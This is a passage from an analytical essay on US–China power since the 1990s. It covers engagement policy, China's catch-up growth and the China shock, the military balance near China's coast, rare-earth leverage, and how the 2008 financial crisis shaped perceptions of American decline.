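China could do little about the carriers at the time. Over the next two decades, without needing to match the American budget, it built missiles and submarines that could threaten such ships near its coast, in what Posen called the contested zone. The 2002 strategy had promised to dissuade this kind of buildup, but in January 2026 the Pentagon wrote of the "speed, scale and quality of China's historic military buildup" in a defense strategy quoted in Axios' *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026).

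American spending may still have delayed the contest. States balance against the strongest state by arming or forming alliances to offset its power. Layne thought in 2006 that China was engaged in "economic prebalancing", which means closing the economic and technological gap first to avoid a premature arms race. A large American military budget gives such a country a good reason to wait, but it doesn't slow the growth that will later pay for its weapons.

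### Reassuring Germany and Japan

The United States had protected West Germany and Japan since the early Cold War, and in return neither had built forces that frightened its neighbours. German reunification put this arrangement in doubt. Poland, France, Britain and the Soviet Union all feared that a united Germany might dominate Europe again. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Structure, Strategy, and American Power* recounts that Bush supported reunification on the condition that Germany stay in NATO, and calmed the French and British by pledging to keep American forces in Europe. Even Gorbachev told Secretary of State James Baker that American troops "can play a containing role". In the treaty that settled the matter, Germany limited its armed forces to 370,000 and reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons.

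Vesser's declassified *FY 94-99 Defense Planning Guidance Sections for Comment* (1992) describes the place of Germany and Japan in an American-led security system as a "less visible" victory, alongside those over the Soviet Union and Iraq. In 1995 the Pentagon committed to keeping about 100,000 troops in East Asia, and Japan went on spending roughly 1 percent of its output on defence for another quarter of a century.

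Reassurance achieved its aim better than the other two instruments. Neither Germany nor Japan built nuclear weapons or the much larger military it could have afforded. Washington deserves only part of the credit, since German and Japanese voters had little desire for military power. Layne adds that internal problems limited what both countries could do. But neither asked the American troops to leave, and when both began to rearm seriously in 2022, they did so against Russia and China, with American encouragement.

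The Trump administration complains that under this arrangement allies "offload" the cost of their defence onto Americans. It wants NATO members to spend 5 percent of their output on defence and take primary responsibility for their own region. In 1992, by contrast, the Pentagon wanted to prevent purely European security arrangements that would undermine NATO. Stronger allies would be useful against China or Russia, but they would also depend less on Washington.

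### Drawing China into institutions and trade

China was outside the alliance system, so Washington hoped to influence it mainly through trade and diplomacy. In 1993 Clinton made the yearly renewal of China's normal tariff rates depend on progress in seven areas of human rights. *China Gets the Message*, a Moscow Times article making the administration's case, described the aim as integrating China into the world economy rather than isolating it. China made only limited progress, American exporters objected, and in May 1994 Clinton dropped the condition. In *The President's News Conference*, Clinton (1994) reminded reporters that China had nuclear weapons and a veto in the Security Council. Congress made the normal rates permanent in 2000, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year.

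Many American leaders expected trade to make China freer. Bush wrote in the 2002 National Security Strategy that there was "a single sustainable model for national success", consisting of freedom, democracy and free enterprise, and that only countries that respected human rights and political freedom could be sure of future prosperity. If he was right, the United States did not need to slow China down, because China would either liberalise, and presumably become friendlier, or fall behind. Instead, China grew rich while the Communist Party remained in power.

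Engagement did better by more limited standards. China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, joined most of the major international institutions and has fought no large war since 1979. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued in 2019 that critics had exaggerated how far the policy's architects ever aimed to make China democratic. Rubio, by contrast, prepared to tell senators at his confirmation hearing that China had "cheated" and "hacked" its way to superpower status, as Tandon (2025) reported in *Marco Rubio, Secretary of State nominee, to argue that China 'cheated'*. But China could have become a peer competitor even if it had kept every rule. Neither military spending nor reassurance was meant to slow a trading partner's growth, and opening the American market helped China grow faster.

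### Whether the United States should have slowed China's growth

Washington never seriously considered a preventive war against China, which had nuclear weapons, but Chinese leaders may have feared one. Layne took their slogan of a "peaceful rise" as strong evidence that they feared an American attack or some other preventive move before their economy reached its full potential.

Economic pressure was a more realistic option, and the political scientist John Mearsheimer thinks it was a mistake not to use it. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argued that great powers can never be certain of one another's intentions and are safest when they dominate their own region. He concluded that a rich China would try to dominate Asia whatever its government, and that the United States had a strong interest in slower Chinese growth. In 2021, he wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that engagement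 may have been the worst strategic blunder any country had made in recent history. He thought Washington should have insisted on harsher trade terms and kept tighter control of advanced technology.

Joseph Nye, who worked on Asia policy at the Pentagon in the mid-1990s, defended engagement by arguing that treating China as an enemy would guarantee that it became one, while treating it as a friend would at least leave better outcomes possible. His argument is weak if Mearsheimer is right that China's ambitions follow from its power. But if those ambitions also depend on how other countries treat China, trying to keep it poor could have produced a hostile rival sooner.

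There were also practical obstacles. Mearsheimer himself wrote in the 2014 edition of his book that there was no practical way to slow China's economy without also damaging the American one, and that China could find other trading partners. His two positions are consistent only if the United States had a chance in the 1990s that it later lost. But that chance would have been hard to take, as Clinton showed in 1994 when he abandoned even a conditional threat of higher tariffs within a year of making it. Pressure would have worked much better if Europe and Japan had joined in, but they had little reason to give up a growing market to preserve American primacy. Demanding that they do so would have made it harder to persuade them that American primacy served their interests too.

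The United States could probably have set harsher terms for China in the 1990s, and they might have delayed its rise by some years. They would have been much less likely to keep a country of more than a billion people from ever becoming a peer. The Trump administration agrees with Mearsheimer that engagement rested on mistaken assumptions, which it blames on four successive administrations of both parties. But it wants a "genuinely mutually advantageous economic relationship with Beijing", and in January 2026 the Pentagon wrote that its goal was not to dominate the Chinese or to "strangle or humiliate them".

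## China's growth inside the American-led world economy

China grew into the main rival of the United States while selling to American shoppers, hosting American factories and shipping its goods across seas that the US Navy commanded. In 1978 its GDP per person was $157, compared with $10,565 in the United States, according to World Bank figures compiled by StatisticsTimes (2025). The Communist Party began to reform the economy that December, weeks before Washington and Beijing opened full diplomatic relations. At the time, American presidents wanted a stronger China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

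### From farm reform to export factories

The early reforms were mostly domestic. Collective farms divided their land among households, which could sell whatever they grew beyond the state's quota. Harvests rose, farms needed fewer workers, and small factories owned by towns and villages hired many of the people who left farming. In 1980 Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, opened four "special economic zones" on the southern coast, where foreign companies could build factories, import parts duty-free and export the finished goods.

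Reform stalled after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Deng revived it with a tour of the south in early 1992 and extended it to foreign trade and investment across the country. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) dates the export boom from 1992. Workers moved from farms to factories and from state firms to more productive private ones. Foreign capital came in, and manufacturers adopted foreign technology that China had earlier banned. Between 1998 and 2007 output per worker in Chinese manufacturing rose by 8 percent a year.

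Many of the new plants assembled goods for export, with a foreign company supplying the design and most of the parts. In the mid-2000s this work produced about half of China's exports. It earned little per item at first. The economists Yuqing Xing and Neal Detert estimated that Chinese assembly made up $6.50 of the $179 it cost to manufacture an iPhone in 2009. But the work brought in foreign currency and taught managers and engineers how to run a modern factory.

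When a poorer economy grows fast by adopting technology and methods already in use elsewhere, economists call it catch-up growth. The leading economy has to invent new methods and pay for the attempts that fail, while a follower can buy machines that already work. The follower's advantage shrinks as it has fewer methods left to copy and fewer people left to move out of farming.

### The trade vote of 2000

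Since 1980 Chinese goods had entered the United States at the same low tariffs as most other countries' goods. But the president had to renew this treatment every year, and Congress could overturn the renewal. If Congress had done so, the average tariff on Chinese goods would have risen from about 4 percent to more than 30 percent. In May 2000 the House of Representatives voted 237 to 197 to make the normal rates permanent once China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the Senate agreed in September by 83 to 15. China joined on 11 December 2001.

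The terms of China's WTO membership looked favourable to the United States. China had to cut its tariffs and let foreign firms into banking, insurance and telecommunications, while American tariffs stayed where they were. President Clinton emphasised this, accurately, but his argument left out the value of certainty to companies. A company deciding whether to move a factory to Guangdong no longer had to worry that Congress might shut the product out of its largest market. Membership also entitled China to have textile quotas on its exports lifted in 2005.

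China's share of American manufacturing imports rose from 4.5 percent in 1991 to 10.9 percent in 2001 and 23.1 percent in 2011, according to *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2016).

### How foreign technology reached Chinese companies

Chinese firms acquired much of their technology by buying machines that contained it, and more by licensing it. In 2004 China's railway ministry invited bids for high-speed trains on condition that foreign bidders share their designs with Chinese manufacturers. Kawasaki of Japan, Alstom of France and Bombardier of Canada accepted, and Siemens of Germany followed a year later, because no other country was going to order trains on that scale. Within about a decade their Chinese partners were designing their own trains and competing with the foreign companies abroad. All four companies came from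 countries allied with the United States, but the US government had no say in the sales.

Until 2018 China barred foreign carmakers from owning more than half of a plant there, so General Motors and Volkswagen formed joint ventures with state-owned companies. China had promised on joining the WTO not to make foreign investors hand over technology, but the US Trade Representative concluded in 2018 that Chinese officials still forced them to, through ownership limits and unwritten conditions for permits. The state carmakers seem to have learned less from their partners than Beijing hoped. BYD, which became China's leading maker of electric cars, began instead as a private battery company.

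Chinese hackers and companies stole some of the technology. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to helping hackers in China take files on Boeing's C-17 transport plane and the F-22 and F-35 fighters. Two years later a jury in Wisconsin convicted Sinovel, a Chinese maker of wind turbines, of stealing control software from its American supplier, which had cut almost 700 jobs. Nobody has a reliable figure for the total amount of theft. Theft probably saved China years of work on certain weapons, but it explains little of the rapid rise in productivity across Chinese manufacturing.

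In 2015 the Chinese government published Made in China 2025, a plan to lead in ten advanced industries, including robotics, aircraft and electric vehicles. The plan has not succeeded in all of them, and China still buys most of its airliners from Boeing and Airbus. But in *American Power*, Wu (2026), a Chinese scholar of the United States, points to rapid progress in batteries, solar panels and humanoid robots, and to China's ability to turn new technology into products. Wu thinks American industries from shipbuilding to cars have become worse at this. By 2023 China exported more cars than any other country.

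### Chinese and American output

The table gives both countries' output in trillions of current dollars. The figures up to 2021 are World Bank data from StatisticsTimes. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for China* has the same series for China at market rates. The purchasing-power figures for 2025 come from the Washington think tank CEPR (2026).

| Year | United States | China, market rates | China, purchasing power | China as % of US, market rates | China as % of US, purchasing power |
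|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 6 | 21 |
| 2001 | 10.6 | 1.4 | 4.1 | 13 | 39 |
| 2011 | 15.6 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 49 | 90 |
| 2021 | 23.7 | 18.2 | 29.4 | 77 | 124 |
| 2025 | 30.8 | 19.6 | 41.2 | 64 | 134 |

China's economy is about a third smaller than America's at market exchange rates and a third larger at purchasing power parity. For the market-rate figure, statisticians convert China's output from yuan into dollars at the going exchange rate, so a haircut in Chengdu that costs a quarter as much as one in Chicago adds a quarter as much to output. For the purchasing-power figure, they value both haircuts at the same price. Most things that don't cross borders are cheaper in a poorer country, so its economy looks larger by this measure. In 1991 a dollar's worth of yuan bought 3.3 times as much in China as a dollar did in the United States, and in 2025 it still bought about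 twice as much.

Purchasing power and market exchange rates are both useful for comparing economic strength. A government has to pay the market rate for foreign oil, foreign chips or influence over a borrower in Africa, but it pays its own soldiers and shipyards at home prices. CEPR prefers purchasing power because market-rate comparisons can swing by a tenth in a year when a currency moves, but it is too dismissive of them.

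Purchasing-power figures are also less exact than they look, because they rely on international price surveys published only about every six years. The World Bank's *Tracking GDP in PPP terms shows rapid rise of China and India* shows China overtaking the United States in 2013, while a later version of the Bank's series shows this happening in 2014. The 2017 price survey was the first to show China ahead, and by only half a percent, as the Belfer Center's *How China Compares Internationally in New GDP Figures* noted.

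### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose the leader's economy is R times as large as the follower's, and the follower grows faster by g a year. After t years the ratio between them is R × e^(−gt), where e is the base of natural logarithms. They are equal when that expression comes to 1, which happens after

t = ln R / g years.

If the leader's economy is eight times larger and the follower's grows seven percentage points faster, catching up takes ln 8 / 0.07 = 2.08 / 0.07, or about 30 years. The ratio halves about every ten years, from eight to four, then two, then one. If the follower's economy grew only 3.5 points faster, catching up would take about 60 years.

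In 2001 the American economy was 7.8 times the size of China's at market exchange rates. If China's economy had grown seven percentage points a year faster than America's from then on, the two would have been equal in about 2031. China caught up much faster than that in the first decade, and by 2011 the American economy was twice as large. China's real growth, which excludes inflation, averaged 10.7 percent a year, against 1.8 percent in the United States. Chinese prices also rose faster than American ones and the yuan gained 28 percent against the dollar, which further raised the dollar value of China's output.

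China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it matches American output once the average Chinese person produces a quarter as much as the average American. Japan, with fewer than half as many people as the United States, would have needed to produce more than twice as much per person. Measured at purchasing power parity, Chinese output per person rose from under 5 percent of the American level in 1991 to 32 percent in 2024. China's total output passed that of the United States on this measure while China was still a middle-income country with a great deal left to copy from richer ones.

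### Why the dollar ratio stalled after 2021

China's economy kept growing faster than the American economy after 2021, but its output in dollars fell from 77 percent of the American level in 2021 to 64 percent in 2024. Real output grew 14 percent in China and 8 percent in the United States over those years, which alone would have raised the ratio to 81 percent. But American prices rose about 14 percent while Chinese prices hardly changed, which lowered the ratio to 72 percent. The yuan also lost about 9 percent against the dollar, which lowered it further to 65 percent, close to the World Bank's figure of 64 percent.

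The yuan fell, although the currency of the country with less inflation would normally be expected to rise. A rise would have cancelled much of the effect of higher American inflation. Noahpinion's *How do we measure whether China's economy is "ahead" of America's?* attributes a big part of the drop in China's relative GDP to the currency and a slightly bigger part to American inflation.

Nicholas Lardy, an economist who has studied China for decades, called the drop "transitory" and expected China to start gaining again, Fortune (2024) reported. So far he has been right about growth but wrong about the dollar ratio, which was still 64 percent in 2025. The yuan strengthened in 2026, which should raise the ratio. But the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) 2025 projections, which StatisticsTimes also gives, put China's output at 70 percent of America's in 2030, lower than in 2021.

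Exchange rates are only part of the explanation, because China's real growth has slowed too. The gap between Chinese and American growth averaged almost nine percentage points from 2002 to 2011, but only 4.4 from 2012 to 2021. In October 2026 the IMF cut its forecast of China's growth for the year to 4.5 percent, and a long property slump was still holding down demand, according to The New Indian Express' *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026). With relative prices unchanged, the formula gives another 18 years to parity in dollars if the growth gap settles at 2.5 points, and 45 years if it falls to one point.

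Autor and colleagues had reasons to expect a slowdown. Moving a farmer into a factory, or a factory worker from a wasteful state firm to a private one, raises output only once. After 2007, far fewer private and foreign manufacturers set up in China. President Hu Jintao gave state firms a larger role in industrial plans from 2008, and Xi Jinping went further after 2012. China's manufacturing exports grew more than eight percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world's from 1991 to 2010, but slightly slower than the rest of the world's from 2010 to 2018.

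### The China shock

American factories employed 17.2 million people in 1999 and 11.4 million in 2011. To estimate how much of this decline came from Chinese imports, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where most residents also work. Zones that made furniture or toys in 1990 would soon face heavy Chinese competition, while zones that made aircraft would not. If the exposed zones later lost more jobs than otherwise similar ones, imports were a likely cause.

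Imports can also rise because Americans want more furniture, which would help American furniture makers too. To separate out this effect, the researchers used the growth of China's exports to other rich countries to predict its exports to the United States. If Chinese sales of a product also rose in Germany and Japan, the cause was probably better or cheaper production in China.

Acemoglu and colleagues, a group that included all three, applied the same idea to whole industries. They estimated that American manufacturing would have lost 560,000 fewer jobs by 2011, about a tenth of the actual decline, if Chinese competition had not grown after 1999. Including the effect on suppliers, which lose orders when a factory closes, raised the estimate to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy. A separate comparison of commuting zones, which also captured the fall in local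 spending, gave an estimate of 2.4 million. They had expected other local employers to hire some of the people who lost their jobs, but found no robust evidence of this.

The later study by Autor and colleagues followed the same kinds of places to 2019 and found that they had still not recovered, almost ten years after the import surge levelled off. For every hundred manufacturing jobs lost to imports, total employment fell by about 86. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and adults under 40. Recovery was hardest in towns with few college graduates and only one or two main industries.

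Critics object mainly to turning these comparisons into national totals. If imports cut employment by 5 percent in a furniture town and cheaper goods raise it by 1 percent in Houston, comparing the two gives a difference of six points, which is more than the furniture town lost. AEI's *You Autor Know* makes this objection and adds that populists have used the research to blame trade for far more than it showed. Autor and colleagues concede that their method shows whether exposed places did worse than others but cannot by itself show whether trade reduced manufacturing jobs nationally.

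The objection has some force, because estimates of the national effect differ widely. The 985,000 jobs are 17 percent of the manufacturing decline between 1999 and 2011. Yet Stanford SCCEI's *The China Shock and Its Enduring Effects*, a summary of the later study, attributes 59.3 percent of manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019 to the shock. The periods and methods differ, and the larger figure relies more heavily on adding up local differences. In a comment published with the study, the economist Marianne Bertrand (2021) thought that doubts about the national effect took nothing away from what happened to the hardest-hit communities, which seems right.

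China narrowed the economic gap with the United States by growing, and would have narrowed it just as much if the Americans who lost factory jobs had all found better ones. In models of the whole economy, trade with China generally makes the United States slightly richer overall, but leaves about 6 percent of Americans with lower real incomes. The lasting harm to the United States was political. People in the towns that lost their factories had good reason to doubt that the American-led trading system worked for them, and by the late 2010s neither party defended it with much conviction.

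### Domestic reform or access to the American market

China's growth did not jump after the trade vote of 2000, as it should have if the vote had made China rich. According to StatisticsTimes, growth averaged 9.1 percent a year from 1979 to 1991, 10.4 percent from 1992 to 2001, and 10.7 percent in the ten years after China joined the WTO. Between 2010 and 2017, Chinese growth slowed as reform did, although the American market was just as open as in the decade before. Mexico has had tariff-free access to the United States since 1994, which is better access than China ever got, but its economy has grown by only about 2 percent a year since then.

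But these averages hide a drop in growth to below 8 percent in 1998 and 1999 and a climb to 14 percent by 2007, in step with the export boom. Access to rich markets also paid for imported machinery and gave foreign firms a reason to bring their methods to China, neither of which reform could have done alone. Few of these firms would have built large plants to serve Chinese consumers, who were still poor.

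The two causes were not really separate. Premier Zhu Rongji used the WTO negotiations to force through changes that state firms and their protectors in the Party had resisted. Tens of millions of state workers lost their jobs as a result of these changes. Autor and colleagues treat the reforms tied to WTO entry as part of the same opening.

China's reforms probably determined whether it would grow fast, while access to foreign markets determined how fast it grew and in which industries. The United States controlled only some of that access, because China could also sell to Europe and Japan and buy machinery from them, as it did with trains.

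### Military power near China's coast

Economic growth let China's government pay for a modern military without placing a heavy burden on its people. Military spending stayed a roughly steady share of an economy that doubled in size every seven or eight years, so the military budget roughly doubled each time. SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, estimates that China spent $314 billion on defence in 2024, or 1.7 percent of its output. The United States spent $997 billion, or 3.4 percent. These dollar figures use market exchange rates, which make the gap look larger than it is.

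Most of the money went into keeping American forces at a distance. After the two American carrier groups came to the waters around Taiwan in 1996, China bought destroyers and quiet diesel submarines from Russia, and then learned to build better ones. Around 2010 it fielded the DF-21D, a ballistic missile with a range of about 1,500 kilometres that can steer towards a moving ship. Fighters on American carriers can fly about 1,000 kilometres and back without refuelling, so a carrier close enough to use them over the Taiwan Strait is within the missile's range. Each missile costs a tiny fraction of the $13 billion spent on building the newest carrier. A later missile, the DF-26, can reach the American bases on Guam.

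China also built artificial islands on seven reefs in the South China Sea between 2013 and 2015, and put military runways on three of them. Its neighbours protested and the US Navy sailed ships past the islands, but nobody stopped the construction. The Chinese navy now has more than 370 ships and submarines, while the US Navy has fewer than 300. But American ships are larger on average, and the United States has eleven aircraft carriers to China's three.

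How much China's growth changes the balance of power depends partly on whether a rival must be able to fight across the world or only near its own territory. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that China would find the last step to becoming a superpower unusually hard. It started much further behind the leader in technology than earlier rising powers had, and modern weapons are so complex that wealth no longer turns quickly into military strength. They had a point about fighting across the world, which takes decades of practice with carriers, tankers and foreign bases. The difficulty is much smaller for missiles fired from trucks on China's own territory.

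Jennifer Lind's *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) compares the great powers since 1820 and finds that many competed seriously with the leading power while producing only a quarter or a third as much. The Soviet Union rivaled the United States for decades, though its output peaked at about 44 percent of America's. China passed that level in about 2003 at purchasing power parity, and by 2011 at market exchange rates. Lind's findings suggest that the date of economic parity matters much less than newspapers tend to assume. China could not match American forces in the Atlantic or the Gulf, but to be a serious rival it only had to hold its own near its coast, in what Posen called the contested zone.

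### Rare earths and economic leverage

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which go into the strong, heat-resistant magnets in electric motors, missiles and fighter aircraft. They are not especially rare, but refining them is dirty and difficult. A mine at Mountain Pass, California, was the largest source for much of the late twentieth century. Chinese producers undercut it, and it closed in 2002 after a series of waste spills. In 1995 General Motors sold Magnequench, its magnet business in Indiana, to investors including two Chinese companies with state connections. American regulators approved the sale, and production moved to China over the following years. By the 2020s China refined about 90 percent of the world's rare earths and made a similar share of the magnets.

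On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. It issued few at first. In May Ford shut a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run out of magnets. By then American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent. The two governments agreed to a truce, but China was still slow to issue licences.

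In October China added five more metals to its export controls and claimed the right to license foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. A magnet maker in Germany selling to a customer in Texas could need permission from Beijing. The rule closely resembled the American one that since 2022 had stopped foreign factories from using American tools to make advanced chips for China. Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and China suspended the October rules for a year. In return the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

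China's leverage over rare earth supplies may weaken. When China cut off shipments to Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan found other suppliers and reduced its dependence, and in July 2025 the Pentagon became a shareholder in the company that had reopened the Mountain Pass mine. But new refineries take years to build. For the time being, China, which had entered the world economy by assembling other countries' products, could stop an American assembly line, and Washington had to bargain to restart it.

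## The financial crisis of 2008 and the belief that American dominance was over

In September 2008 an American banking crisis spread around the world, and many people concluded that American dominance was over. China's output that year was still a little under a third of America's at market exchange rates. The crisis damaged American power, but it changed beliefs about that power much more.

### From mortgages to a world banking crisis

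In the early 2000s American lenders gave mortgages to millions of people with poor credit or unproven incomes. Banks pooled the loans and sold bonds that paid investors out of the monthly mortgage payments. Rating agencies gave most of these bonds their highest ratings, assuming that house prices would not fall across the whole country at once. Prices began to fall nationwide in 2006. Borrowers defaulted, the bonds lost value, and outsiders could not tell how many bad bonds each bank held.

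Banks could have absorbed losses of this size if they had bought the bonds with long-term money. But many had borrowed for days or weeks at a time and had to keep renewing the loans. When their lenders became nervous and refused to renew, even a bank with plenty of assets could run out of cash. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, and after that banks hardly trusted one another. Credit dried up for ordinary companies, even outside the United States. European banks were especially exposed, because they had borrowed dollars to buy American bonds and had few dollar deposits.

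### The cost to the United States

American output fell by about 4 percent between the end of 2007 and the middle of 2009, and unemployment reached 10 percent. Tax revenue dropped while Congress paid for bank rescues and a stimulus. Federal debt held by the public doubled, from 35 percent of output in 2007 to 70 percent in 2012.

In November 2008, China announced its own stimulus of four trillion yuan, or about $586 billion. The money, equal to an eighth of the country's annual output, went into railways, roads, housing and rebuilding after an earthquake in Sichuan. State banks and local governments supplied most of it, and the local governments have struggled with the debts ever since. But China's economy grew by more than 9 percent in 2009, while the American economy shrank.

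Wu points out that the American share of world output fell from more than 30 percent after the Cold War to below 25 percent in 2008. Most of that fall came before Lehman failed, and much of it reflected a weak dollar. A euro cost about 90 cents at the start of 2002 and almost $1.60 in July 2008.

The United States also had to share economic leadership with more countries. Since the 1970s it had discussed the world economy mainly with the other members of the G7, a club of rich democracies. In November 2008 President Bush invited the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Brazil, and within a year they had declared it their main forum for economic cooperation. *The Irony of Global Economic Governance* (Drezner 2012) describes similar changes in less visible bodies. For instance, the committee that writes the world's banking rules grew from 13 members to 27. Governments also agreed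 to give China the third-largest vote in the IMF, although Congress delayed this until the end of 2015. The United States kept enough votes to veto the IMF's most important decisions.

### Dollars for foreign central banks

European banks needed dollars, but their own central banks could print only euros, pounds and francs. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, supplied them through swap lines. The Fed exchanges dollars for the same value of a foreign central bank's currency, and the two agree to reverse the exchange on a set date at the same rate, with interest for the Fed. Meanwhile, the foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own commercial banks and takes the loss if one of them fails to repay.

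The Fed opened the first swap lines in December 2007 and removed the limits on the largest ones in October 2008. Lending through them peaked at about $580 billion that December, more than a quarter of the Fed's balance sheet. The IMF, which lends to countries in trouble, had about $250 billion available to lend at the time.

The Federal Reserve gave dollar swap lines to fourteen foreign central banks. Most served rich allies, but the Fed also chose Brazil, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, with up to $30 billion each, and turned Iceland down. Burrows and Harris (2009), in *Revisiting the Future*, wrote that deciding "to whom one extends swap lines" was as much foreign policy as economics. For a few months the Fed acted as central bank to much of the world, and it needed no treaty or vote in Congress to do so. This was closer to the global coordination Bostrom described than anything the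 United States achieved through treaties in the 1990s. But this power did not give the United States control over other governments' budgets. At the G20 summit in Toronto in June 2010, American officials argued for more stimulus, but most of Europe chose austerity.

Investors reacted to the American crisis by buying dollars. By late October 2008 a euro cost about $1.25, and in December some lenders accepted no interest on short-term loans to the US government. Burrows and Harris suspected that much of the dollar's rise came from investors closing out positions they had financed in dollars, rather than from faith in the United States. Either way, the demand showed how much of the world's business was done in dollars. In March 2009 the governor of China's central bank, Zhou Xiaochuan, proposed replacing the dollar as the main reserve currency with one issued by the IMF. But China kept adding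 to its holdings of US government debt. According to Drezner, creditors such as China had overestimated the leverage those holdings gave them, and found that they had tied their own interests to the dollar.

The crisis also hurt most of America's competitors. Emerging stock markets lost more than half their value in the months after September 2008, although some economists had thought that developing countries were "decoupling", or becoming able to grow without American customers. The eurozone fell into a second recession in 2011, when investors began to doubt that Greece, Spain and Italy could pay their debts. The United States regained its pre-crisis output in 2011, while the eurozone took until about 2015. The United States therefore became weaker relative to China but stronger relative to Europe, which most commentators in 1990 had expected to become a great power.

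### Forecasts and opinion polls

The most quoted official forecast appeared in November 2008, two months after Lehman's collapse. *Global Trends 2025* (2008), a public report by the National Intelligence Council, which writes long-range assessments for American intelligence, predicted that the international system would be "a global multipolar one" by 2025. It also predicted that the United States would remain the most powerful country but would be "less dominant", even in military affairs.

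News reports made this forecast sound more drastic. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, objected to a National Public Radio headline that by 2025 the United States "Won't Be World Power". The analysts had based their forecast on long-term trends such as China's growth, not on the crash. On 12 September 2008, three days before Lehman failed, Democracy Now!'s *Intel Analysis Foresees Declining US Dominance* (2008) quoted their prediction that American leadership would decline "at an accelerating pace". But readers encountered the forecast during the financial panic. Burrows, the report's principal drafter, and Harris, who had worked on it with him, wrote the following April that the crisis seemed to be speeding up the move to multipolarity. They also noted that the United States had usually recovered from recessions faster than its rivals, and wondered whether it might do so again.

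Public opinion moved much faster than output. Across fourteen countries that the Pew Research Center polled in both 2008 and 2012, the median share of people naming the United States as the world's leading economic power fell from 45 to 36 percent, while the share naming China rose from 22 to 42 percent. Few respondents were likely thinking of purchasing power parity, the only measure by which China's output came close. Nye (2012), in *The Twenty-First Century Will Not Be a Post-American World*, cites polls in which most people in 15 of 22 countries said that China had replaced or would replace America as the leading superpower, and Americans were evenly divided.

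Chinese strategists disagreed about whether American decline gave China an opening. From mid-2009 the Communist Party's training school and a research institute attached to the security ministry held closed conferences on the question. Many military analysts thought the balance of power had reached a turning point. Moderates replied that power had not shifted much and that China should still follow Deng Xiaoping's advice to avoid a confrontation. As late as March 2010 the institute's head, Cui Liru, told students that China had no choice but to enter an order the United States dominated.

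### Layne and Drezner on what the crisis proved

Christopher Layne had long argued that other powers would end American dominance, and in *This Time It's Real* (2012) he declared that the world was no longer unipolar. He thought the crisis had vindicated the writers who predicted American decline in the 1980s, and who had seemed wrong after the Soviet Union collapsed and Japan's economy slumped. He argued that China was rising, and that American debts would eventually force cuts in military spending and put the dollar's status at risk. He also rejected the hope that the United States could preserve its order by strengthening the institutions it had built after 1945, because he thought they rested on American power and would weaken with it.

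Drezner, who admits that he had been among the pessimists, found that the same institutions had coped. World trade and industrial output fell faster in the first months of this crisis than after the stock market crash of 1929. Four years later, industrial output was 10 percent above its starting level, whereas at the same point in the Depression it was still a third below. Seventeen of the G20's members broke their promise not to restrict trade, but the new barriers in the first year affected less than 0.8 percent of world trade. The Depression is a low standard for comparison, and Drezner concedes that rich countries recovered slowly. Still, avoiding a second Depression was an achievement, as a review of his later book in Boston Review agreed.

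Drezner's and Layne's findings are more compatible than their titles suggest. Drezner attributes the recovery partly to American power, along with the number of existing institutions and a fair amount of agreement among economists. Britain had 4 percent of the world's gold when it was trying to lead the monetary system in the early 1930s, whereas the United States still had a quarter of the world's capital markets in 2010. Drezner also found that governments cooperated better on finance, where the United States was strong, than on trade, where its share of world imports had fallen from 18.1 percent in 2001 to 12.3 percent a decade later. If that pattern holds, Layne was right that a large enough American decline would harm the institutions. He was wrong, or at least much too early, to think the decline had already gone that far.

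Brooks and Wohlforth blame this kind of mistake on the habit of counting poles. In the 1980s the same habit led scholars to make the opposite mistake, and almost none noticed that the Soviet Union was about to stop being a pole.

### Whether the crisis made China more assertive

Rush Doshi, a political scientist who later worked on China policy in Biden's White House, makes the best case that it did. In *The Long Game* (2021), he reads decades of Communist Party speeches and documents and finds that Chinese strategy changes with the leadership's estimate of the balance of power. Deng's guideline had been to hide China's capabilities, bide its time and accomplish something where it could. In July 2009 President Hu Jintao told a gathering of Chinese ambassadors that the balance had shifted and that China should "actively" accomplish something. The added word matters because Party officials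 choose such formulas with great care. According to Doshi, China had until then concentrated on blunting American power, with submarines and missiles that could keep the US Navy away. Now it began to build its own order in Asia, with aircraft carriers and new institutions such as the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

Alastair Iain Johnston, who had access to Chinese officials and analysts at the time, doubts that China's diplomacy changed much. Johnston (2013), in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?*, defines assertive diplomacy as explicitly threatening another country with clearly harsher consequences than before. He examines seven events of 2009 and 2010 that American commentators had cited as proof of a new attitude, and finds a sharp turn towards a harder line only in the South China Sea.

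Several of the other examples look weak. When President Obama met the Dalai Lama in February 2010, the Chinese foreign ministry used slightly milder language than it had after a similar meeting in 2007. Beijing made a new threat to sanction American companies that sold arms to Taiwan, but Johnston found no sign that it had done so. The widely repeated story that China had declared the South China Sea a "core interest", like Taiwan and Tibet, came largely from one anonymous source in The New York Times. An American official who was in the room later wrote that no Chinese official had said this.

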